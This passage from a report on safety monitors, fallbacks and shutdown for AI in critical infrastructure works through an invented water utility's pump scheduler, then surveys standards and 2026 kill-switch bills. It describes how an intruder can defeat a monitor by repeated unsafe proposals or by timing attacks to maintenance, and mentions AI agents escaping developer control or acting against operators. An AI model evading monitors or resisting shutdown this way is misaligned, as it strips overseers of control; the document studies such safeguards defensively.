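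They measured the monitors with three quantities from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). *Safety gain* is the hazard that a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and *availability cost* is what the system loses through needless rejections. In the utility's first calculation, reversion removes 1.862 of the two hazards a year and leaves 0.138. Spurious reversions add 0.01, a harm that engineers can easily overlook if they count these reversions only as lost service.

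### When one cause defeats the protection

The formula assumes that the alarm and the fallback are no more likely to fail during a scheduler fault than at any other time. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption. If the utility had only one level gauge, and it stuck at 70% once every ten years, the scheduler would leave the pumps off each time because the tank appeared full enough. The alarm would stay silent for the same reason, and the fallback would leave the pumps off too.

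One such failure every ten years is 0.1 a year, or 5% of the scheduler's two dangerous faults. If *c* is the share of faults in which a common cause defeats the protection, the formula becomes

hazards per year = λ[*c* + (1 − *c*)(*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*)] + *sr*.

With *c* = 0.05, the total rises from about 0.15 to about 0.24.

| Source of hazards | No common cause, per year | Common cause in 5% of faults, per year |
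|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0 | 0.100 |
| Missed or late alarm | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Failed handover or fallback | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Spurious reversion | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.148 | 0.241 |

The common cause is now the largest source of hazards. Even an otherwise perfect alarm and fallback would leave 0.11 hazards a year if both still depended on the faulty gauge.

A gauge failure does so much damage because it both causes the scheduler's fault and disables the protection. If the scheduler had its own gauge, a failure of the protection's gauge would matter only if the scheduler happened to be at fault on the same day. With one gauge failure every ten years, each lasting a day, that would happen about once every 1,800 years. Giving only the fallback a separate gauge would not help, because the alarm would still miss the fault and the fallback would never take over.

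A second copy of the same software is also poor protection. *GURU* cites operating experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is *design diversity*, or building the parts in different ways.

Learned components can share faults even when their hardware is separate. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have 90% precision and recall, a majority vote raises both to 99.1%. Rain might make all five less accurate, but their errors would probably differ, so the system could detect the disagreement. If an object was missing from all their training data, they might all fail to detect it and agree on the wrong answer. The templates therefore require evidence of how independent the sensors' failures are. Engineers should include any dependence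 they cannot remove in the calculation, as the utility did with *c*.

### Testing the argument with known objections

Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with experts to collect defeaters, or objections, for systems that use a monitor, which they call a *guard*. Most of the defeaters change a number in the formula. Here are some of them, with examples from the invented utility.

| Objection | Example at the invented utility | What it changes |
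|---|---|---|
| The guard sometimes takes too long | A busy network delays the gauge reading by 10 minutes | *m* |
| Tests do not cover the whole permitted region | Every drill began with the tank above 50% | The evidence for *f* |
| Parts receive conflicting information | The switch has a pump recorded as running, and the fallback has it as stopped | *f* |
| The sensor and the guard find the same situations difficult | Ice blocks both level gauges | *c* |
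| The guard goes out of date | New housing raises the fastest fall in the tank from 2 to 3 points a minute, so the limit should be 44% instead of 36% | *m* and *f* |
| The guard is overzealous | It puts healthy stations on the fallback during the morning peak | *s* and *r* |
| Nobody has defined the threat | The analysis covers only accidental faults | The use of the formula itself |

Their remedies are to gather more or better evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim or change the argument. For example, the utility could narrow its claim to tank levels above 50%, and have the switch enforce that limit, until it has held drills with the tank nearly empty.

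Engineers first have to ask whether a useful guard is possible. They need a permitted region that is safe, leaves the learned component enough freedom to be useful, and is easier to check than the component itself. Even then, a small change in the component's input can cause a large change in its output, and the guard may not detect this instability if both outputs are inside the region.

#### Overzealous monitors

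An alarm that goes off too easily can endanger a system that was coping well. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went through a series of stalls. Its monitoring equipment treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the equipment triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

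Such harm matters more as the learned component gets better. If retraining cut the scheduler's dangerous faults from two a year to one every 100 years, λ would be 0.01. With the original values for the other terms, the utility would have 0.0107 hazards a year with reversion and 0.01 without it, so the protection would cause slightly more hazards than it prevented. The utility would then need fewer or less hazardous spurious reversions, although it might keep the arrangement to protect against misuse.

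A single value of *r* can also hide the worst cases. One station can revert almost harmlessly, but six reverting together could empty the reservoir they share. If a tenth of spurious reversions affected all six stations and 5% of those caused a hazard, the average *r* would be about 0.006. Spurious reversions would then cause 0.059 hazards a year, more than failures of the handover and fallback.

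Some fallbacks are disruptive every time they are used. In the simulations by Lazarus and colleagues, a drone's fallback cut the thrust and opened a parachute, which ended the flight. They trained the switch with a large penalty for leaving the permitted area and a smaller one for opening the parachute. Raising the parachute penalty made the switch less likely to trigger the fallback. They used a simple linear formula instead of a neural network so that engineers could inspect the switch. The trained switch consistently performed better than their hand-designed one.

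### Why misuse has no fault rate

The formula treats dangerous faults as accidents that happen at random times, but an intruder can choose the time. For example, *f* might be 2% because maintenance puts the fallback out of service for about seven days a year. A random fault has a 2% chance of occurring on one of those days, but an intruder who has read the maintenance calendar can wait for one of them. Similarly, an intruder who learns which attacks the alarm misses will use those.

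Past experience doesn't give a reliable λ for misuse either. A utility might have no intrusions for ten years and then several in a month after someone publishes a flaw in its login software. Many utilities can become targets at once, as more than 100 US water systems did in July 2026.

An intruder can also keep proposing unsafe commands until the switch accepts one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* considers a switch that tests each proposed command separately and accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that the switch accepts at least one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Repeated attempts can also happen without an intruder, because some learned planners automatically propose another command after a rejection.

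Under the paper's remedy, the switch works out the whole set of safe commands before considering any proposal, then accepts only commands in that set. The remaining risk is that the set contains an unsafe command. Repeated proposals don't increase this risk, even if they come from an intruder who can see the plant's true condition. The proof requires that the proposer has no other route to the equipment.

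The risks of successive decisions still add up. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad set, a scheduler that acts every five minutes has a risk of up to about 10% a year of producing one. Below the invented utility's 36% limit, the switch accepts nothing from the scheduler, however often an intruder tries, so the main uncertainty is whether the gauge is right.

For misuse, the utility should replace the yearly rate with a conditional claim that nobody can use the scheduler to take the tank below 20% as long as the gauges, the switch and the fallback are intact. The evidence for this claim is a list of everything an intruder would have to reach to defeat it, with a test of each barrier. The claim does not cover an intruder who can send commands directly to the pumps.

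*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates protections for AI agents by expert judgement, and gives some of them two ratings. An agent's record of its reasoning is strong evidence about errors and unintended drift, but it has no value against an adversary who controls the component that writes it. The invented utility should likewise rate each safeguard once for faults and once for misuse, since the scheduler's log might be useful after a bad forecast but worthless after an intrusion.

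Bloomfield and colleagues also warn of adversaries who force a system into degraded operation. If an adversary triggered a reversion every night, *s* would be 365, and the reversions alone would cause about 0.37 hazards a year, more than twice the original total from all causes.

### Comparing reversion with the alternatives

The utility could instead verify the scheduler, let it only advise the operators, or not use it.

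| Option | What the safety claim depends on | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | The alarm, the switch and the fallback | An affordable fallback exists and the plant leaves time to reach it |
| Verification | A proof about the learned component and an exact statement of what it must do | The component is small and seldom changes, or no fallback could take over in time |
| Advice only | People with enough time and their own information | Decisions are few and slow |
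| No learned component | The rules | The learned component saves little, or a hazard would be extremely costly |

Verification is the most direct option, but it is difficult for neural networks. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that they are much harder to inspect than systems built from explicit statements and rules. A typical check is whether a network could classify two inputs differently even though they look identical to a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes severe problems in formally verifying large models, because of their size and because it is hard to specify what they should do. A proof about a model is useful only if engineers can connect it to what the whole system must do.

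It might be possible to prove that a small scheduler with a few inputs behaves correctly. On the original figures, verification would have to reduce the scheduler's dangerous faults from two a year to about 0.15 to match reversion. Each retraining would need a new proof. A proof that the scheduler always follows its target level would not have helped on the night of the intrusion, because the intruder changed the target.

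Limiting the scheduler to advice prevents it from controlling the pumps directly, so an intruder would have to persuade an operator to carry out a bad command. But the operator then replaces the alarm and must catch about 93% of dangerous advice to match the safety of reversion. That is unlikely when each of six stations gets a recommendation every five minutes, or 1,728 a day in total. Google gave up a similar arrangement for its cooling systems. An operator could realistically review one pumping plan a day, but the plan would respond less well to changes in demand.

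Luckcuck recommends limiting the number of components that are hard to analyse, and using explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems. The invented utility could go further and run the pumps on the 40% and 80% rule all the time. This would add $300 a day to its electricity bill, or about $110,000 a year. If the rule caused no hazards of its own, the utility would avoid 0.148 hazards a year, at a cost of about $740,000 each. With the common cause included, the cost per hazard avoided falls to about $450,000.

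The rule would in fact cause some hazards, so the true prices are higher. But if a low tank costs the city several million dollars, because firefighters run out of water or a hospital has to close, the scheduler may not be worth having. A second gauge would cost far less than a year without the scheduler, so the utility should add one to remove the common cause before deciding whether to keep the scheduler.

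## What standards, guidance and law ask for

The invented utility chose to keep a fallback, an alarm and a procedure for bringing the scheduler back, though few rules would have required them. Several public texts call for a way to switch an AI system off, and some also call for something to take its place. Most of these texts are voluntary, and hardly any cover switching the system back on.

### Voluntary guidance

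The most relevant text is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance on AI in industrial control mentioned earlier. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025. *Operational technology* means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps. The guidance is voluntary and is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

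The main request on fallback from CISA and ASD's ACSC is that operators have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also want operators to set thresholds for defaulting to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. They say contracts with vendors should specify when AI features can be disabled or enabled and give the operator control over this.

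In the invented example, a threshold on outputs would not have helped on the night of the intrusion, because the scheduler's commands looked normal. The guidance does call for intrusion detection, and for operators to add the procedure for bypassing or replacing an AI system to their incident response plans. But each operator has to decide which security alarms should start a reversion, and whether a person has to approve it first.

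Some of the other advice would make a fallback more dependable. Operators should ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor. Vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action, which would give operators another source of alarms. Staff should practise checking the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses, to keep the skills they need when the AI is off.

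The agencies recommend that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. This counts against the invented utility, whose scheduler sets pump speeds every five minutes without anyone's approval. The utility could argue that the 36% limit and the fallback are better safeguards than a person approving every command, but it would have to justify that claim.

The guidance has very little on reinstatement. Operators should define a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from a backup, and they should test AI systems away from live equipment first. The guidance doesn't cover who approves a return, what evidence they need, or whether a retrained model has to start the checks again. So an operator could follow all of it and still switch a scheduler back on as soon as the alarm stopped.

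The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary but covers more of the sequence. Under its item Manage 2.4, any organisation that develops or uses AI should have mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests reviewing the thresholds for deactivation and the plans for backup systems, analysing the root cause afterwards, and setting criteria for redeploying updated components. Each organisation has to choose these criteria itself.

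### Technical standards

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. So engineers still rely on standards written for conventional equipment.

The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic systems that people's safety depends on, across all industries. The second edition was published in 2010. It applies to those who design, install and run such systems, but they have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. At the invented utility, it would fit the gauges, the switch and the fallback better than it would fit the scheduler.

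The standard grades a safety function by how rarely it fails. If a plant needs the function no more than once a year, the lowest grade, *safety integrity level 1*, requires the average chance of failure each time it is needed to be below one in 10, and level 2 requires it to be below one in 100.

On the earlier invented figures, the alarm misses 5% of faults, and the handover or fallback fails in 2% of the rest. The whole chain so fails in 6.9% of faults, which is good enough for level 1, the lowest grade. If a common cause also defeats the protection in 5% of faults, the figure rises to 11.6%, which is too high for level 1. This comparison applies only if the scheduler has at most one dangerous fault a year. Above that rate, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. A low enough failure rate isn't sufficient, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers develop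 and check the equipment.

IEC 61508 partly covers return to service. Before engineers modify a safety system, they have to analyse the effect of the change and go back to the appropriate stage of the safety work. This would apply if the utility altered its switch after an incident, but it would not obviously apply to the scheduler if the safety case treats it as an untrusted component.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI for engineers. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. Its official summary includes the invented utility's arrangement, in which safety functions that contain no AI protect equipment that an AI system controls. The summary doesn't cover how the AI system regains control. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will set requirements.

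For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes *run-time assurance*, the aviation industry's name for a monitor and a switch that keep a complex function within safe limits. The scope of the 2021 edition covers the parts of such a system, the requirements for each part, and how to determine the safe limits. ASTM developed the standard with drones in mind but notes that it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. Designers have to follow it only where an aviation authority requires it. The standard covers the alarm and the fallback, but its published scope doesn't mention switching back to the complex function.

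### Binding law in Europe and Montana

The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. A utility that built its own scheduler could be both a provider and a deployer.

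Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Such a shutdown would leave the invented utility's pumps with no controller.

Article 15 covers that gap only partly. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback is therefore optional under the Act, although a stop button is required. Article 15 also requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to detect and respond to attacks such as corrupted training data.

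The Act has no procedure for switching a system back on after an alarm. But if a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Switching a scheduler back on unchanged after an intrusion would not require a new assessment, though thoroughly retraining it might.

The Act might not treat the invented scheduler as high-risk. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure endangers people or property. The scheduler's purpose is to save electricity. If the switch and the fallback keep the tank above 20% whatever the scheduler does, the utility could argue that a scheduler failure endangers nobody. A regulator might reply that the protection can fail too, as the 6.9% shows.

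The Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Utilities should check the date in the current consolidated text before making plans.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. Whoever deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy and, in doing so, consider NIST's framework, an international AI management standard or another recognised framework. The section doesn't directly require an alarm, a fallback or a means of switching the AI off. NIST's framework does cover deactivation, but a utility that chose it would only have to consider that guidance.

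### The American kill-switch proposals

In 2026, US politicians proposed rules for shutting down the largest AI models. These rules would not cover the invented scheduler, which is far too small. But a utility could buy a scheduler that runs on a large company's model, and an order to shut down that model would also switch off the scheduler.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It places duties on companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

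These companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Incidents include interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a model acting against its operator's instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure.

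Fallback appears only among the things officials must consider when they write the rules. These include a graduated set of measures, one of which is moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders repeats neither point. It requires the response to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but doesn't mention the people who depend on the model.

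Throttling, another of the measures, could be worse for a plant than shutting the model down. Suppose a throttled model sent the invented utility's pump commands every 20 minutes instead of every five. In the worst case, the tank could fall by 40 percentage points between commands. The 36% limit would still protect the city, but a plant without such a limit might be safer if the model were shut down. A switch should therefore treat late commands as an alarm.

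A company that received an order would have to notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and its likely effect on them, but the bill doesn't require advance notice. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and no reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a utility could wait a week for a first decision and should expect its fallback to run for longer than that. The company could also go to court.

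The bill has no procedure for restarting a model once the cause is gone. Companies must preserve the *weights*, the numbers that a model learned in training, which would at least let them restore the same version. They could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency section, but the bill sets no penalty for disruption caused by a shutdown, so a company in doubt would have good reason to shut down more than it needs to.

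Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise it will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it.

A second proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies control the switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

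There are arguments for giving the switch to either the developer or the government. A developer usually understands its model better than a government department does, and can act sooner. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that a developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

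California has gone no further than recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September didn't itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a way to require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with such a requirement two years earlier. The state released the recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they will create no new duty for companies unless the state turns them into law.

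| Text | Is it binding? | Whom it addresses | Alarm | Fallback | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | No | Infrastructure operators | Thresholds and security monitoring | Traditional automation or manual control | Almost nothing |
| NIST framework and playbook | No | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Thresholds for deactivation | Backup systems | Each organisation sets criteria |
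| IEC 61508 | Only if a law, regulator or contract adopts it | Makers and operators of safety equipment | Yes, as part of a safety function | Yes, as part of a safety function | Changes to the safety equipment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Engineers | Safety functions without AI | Safety functions without AI | Not in its summary |
| ASTM F3269 | Only if an aviation authority requires it | Aircraft designers | A monitor | A recovery function | Not in its published scope |
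| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight and detection of attacks | Suggested | Only after a substantial modification |
| Montana's act | Yes | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Only through the chosen framework | Only through the chosen framework | Only through the chosen framework |
| U.S. House of Representatives bill | Not law | Large AI companies | An official finds that an incident has occurred | Officials must consider it | Appeals only |

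### When one order puts everyone on the fallback

An order to stop a widely used model would cause a spurious reversion for most operators, since nothing would be wrong at their own plants. It would also reach every operator using the model at the same time.

This has already happened on a small scale. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that US export controls temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic in about June 2026. Probably few plants depended on them yet, because the models were new. A provider can also cause a mass reversion without any order, through an outage or by retiring a model.

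Suppose 200 water utilities use schedulers that run on the same company's model. If each has 10 spurious reversions a year, about five or six revert on a typical day. The order makes all 200 revert within minutes. At the earlier rate of one hazard per 1,000 spurious reversions, the chance that at least one tank runs too low is 18%.

But that figure applies only if each utility reverts while its neighbours are running normally. If reverting at the same time made each of the 200 reversions 10 times as likely to cause a hazard, the chance of at least one hazard would be 87%, and the expected number of hazards would be two.

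Some increase is to be expected because the utilities share resources. Each invented scheduler keeps its pumps off during the morning peak, when electricity is expensive, but the 40% and 80% rule ignores the price. If each utility's pumps draw 2 megawatts and half the utilities start pumping at the peak, the grid has to supply an extra 200 megawatts that its operator had no reason to forecast. The utilities would also be calling the same vendor and the same emergency contractors. Waymo's backlog after the San Francisco power cut came from a similar surge in requests for help.

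In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe the conditions that make such an event more likely. Private investment in AI is going mainly to a handful of companies, while AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. Data centres in turn need power, water and telecommunications, so a shutdown that disrupted the grid could slow the recovery of the AI systems that help to run it. They expect AI to displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course, and want safeguards in place before adding them becomes too expensive.

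How many plants revert to rules depends on where someone switches the AI off. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that different organisations control different interventions, and that the organisation in control may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. They suggest that narrow measures, such as blocking internet addresses or restricting access, could stop a malicious user of a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped its developer's control may need broader ones. Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses as a ladder, and the table applies its main steps to the invented utilities.

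| Measure | Who carries it out | Which utilities lose their scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one account's access | The developer or cloud provider | The one with that account |
| Shut down the model | The developer | All 200, except any that run their own copy |
| Shut down a data centre | The data centre's operator | Those it serves, including users of other models |
| Cut a data centre's network connections | Several network companies | The same ones, if the companies find every connection |
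| Cut its electricity | The power utility or grid operator | The same ones, once backup power runs out |

Misuse of one utility's account therefore seldom justifies falling back to rules anywhere else. A broad order is easier to justify when the model itself is dangerous or when nobody can tell which accounts are affected.

The broadest measures are also unreliable. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough to stop it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also argue that the proposed laws concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. A utility whose scheduler is damaging its pumps can stop it within a minute using its own switch, and shouldn't count on a government order to do so.

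A utility can prepare for an order much as it prepares for any other alarm. Its switch should revert to the rules when commands stop arriving, without waiting for the official notice. The fallback must not run in the same cloud or on the same model as the AI component. A utility can easily miss a shared model, because a second vendor's product may use the first vendor's model under another name. TechTarget advises technology managers to cover AI intervention in vendor contracts even before the law requires it. The contract could require the vendor to disclose which model the product uses and to warn of any planned withdrawal.

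No single utility can prepare for the effect on the others. A regulator could keep a list of the plants that depend on each major model, so that officials have some idea of what an order would disrupt. It could also hold joint drills, starting with perhaps 10 utilities on a mild night and adding more if the grid and the reservoirs cope.

Switching the schedulers back on needs coordination too. If officials lifted the order and all 200 schedulers restarted that evening, they might all schedule pumping for the same cheap hour to refill their tanks. The grid would then face the opposite problem, with up to 400 megawatts of pumping starting at once. The utilities should restart their schedulers in groups, and the vendor's capacity may force them to. If each restart takes one engineer four days and the vendor has 10 engineers, the last utilities will be back in service after 80 working days.

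Lifting the order would also show only that officials no longer considered the model too dangerous to run. If the developer had corrected the model while the order was in force, each utility would have to repeat its shadow running.
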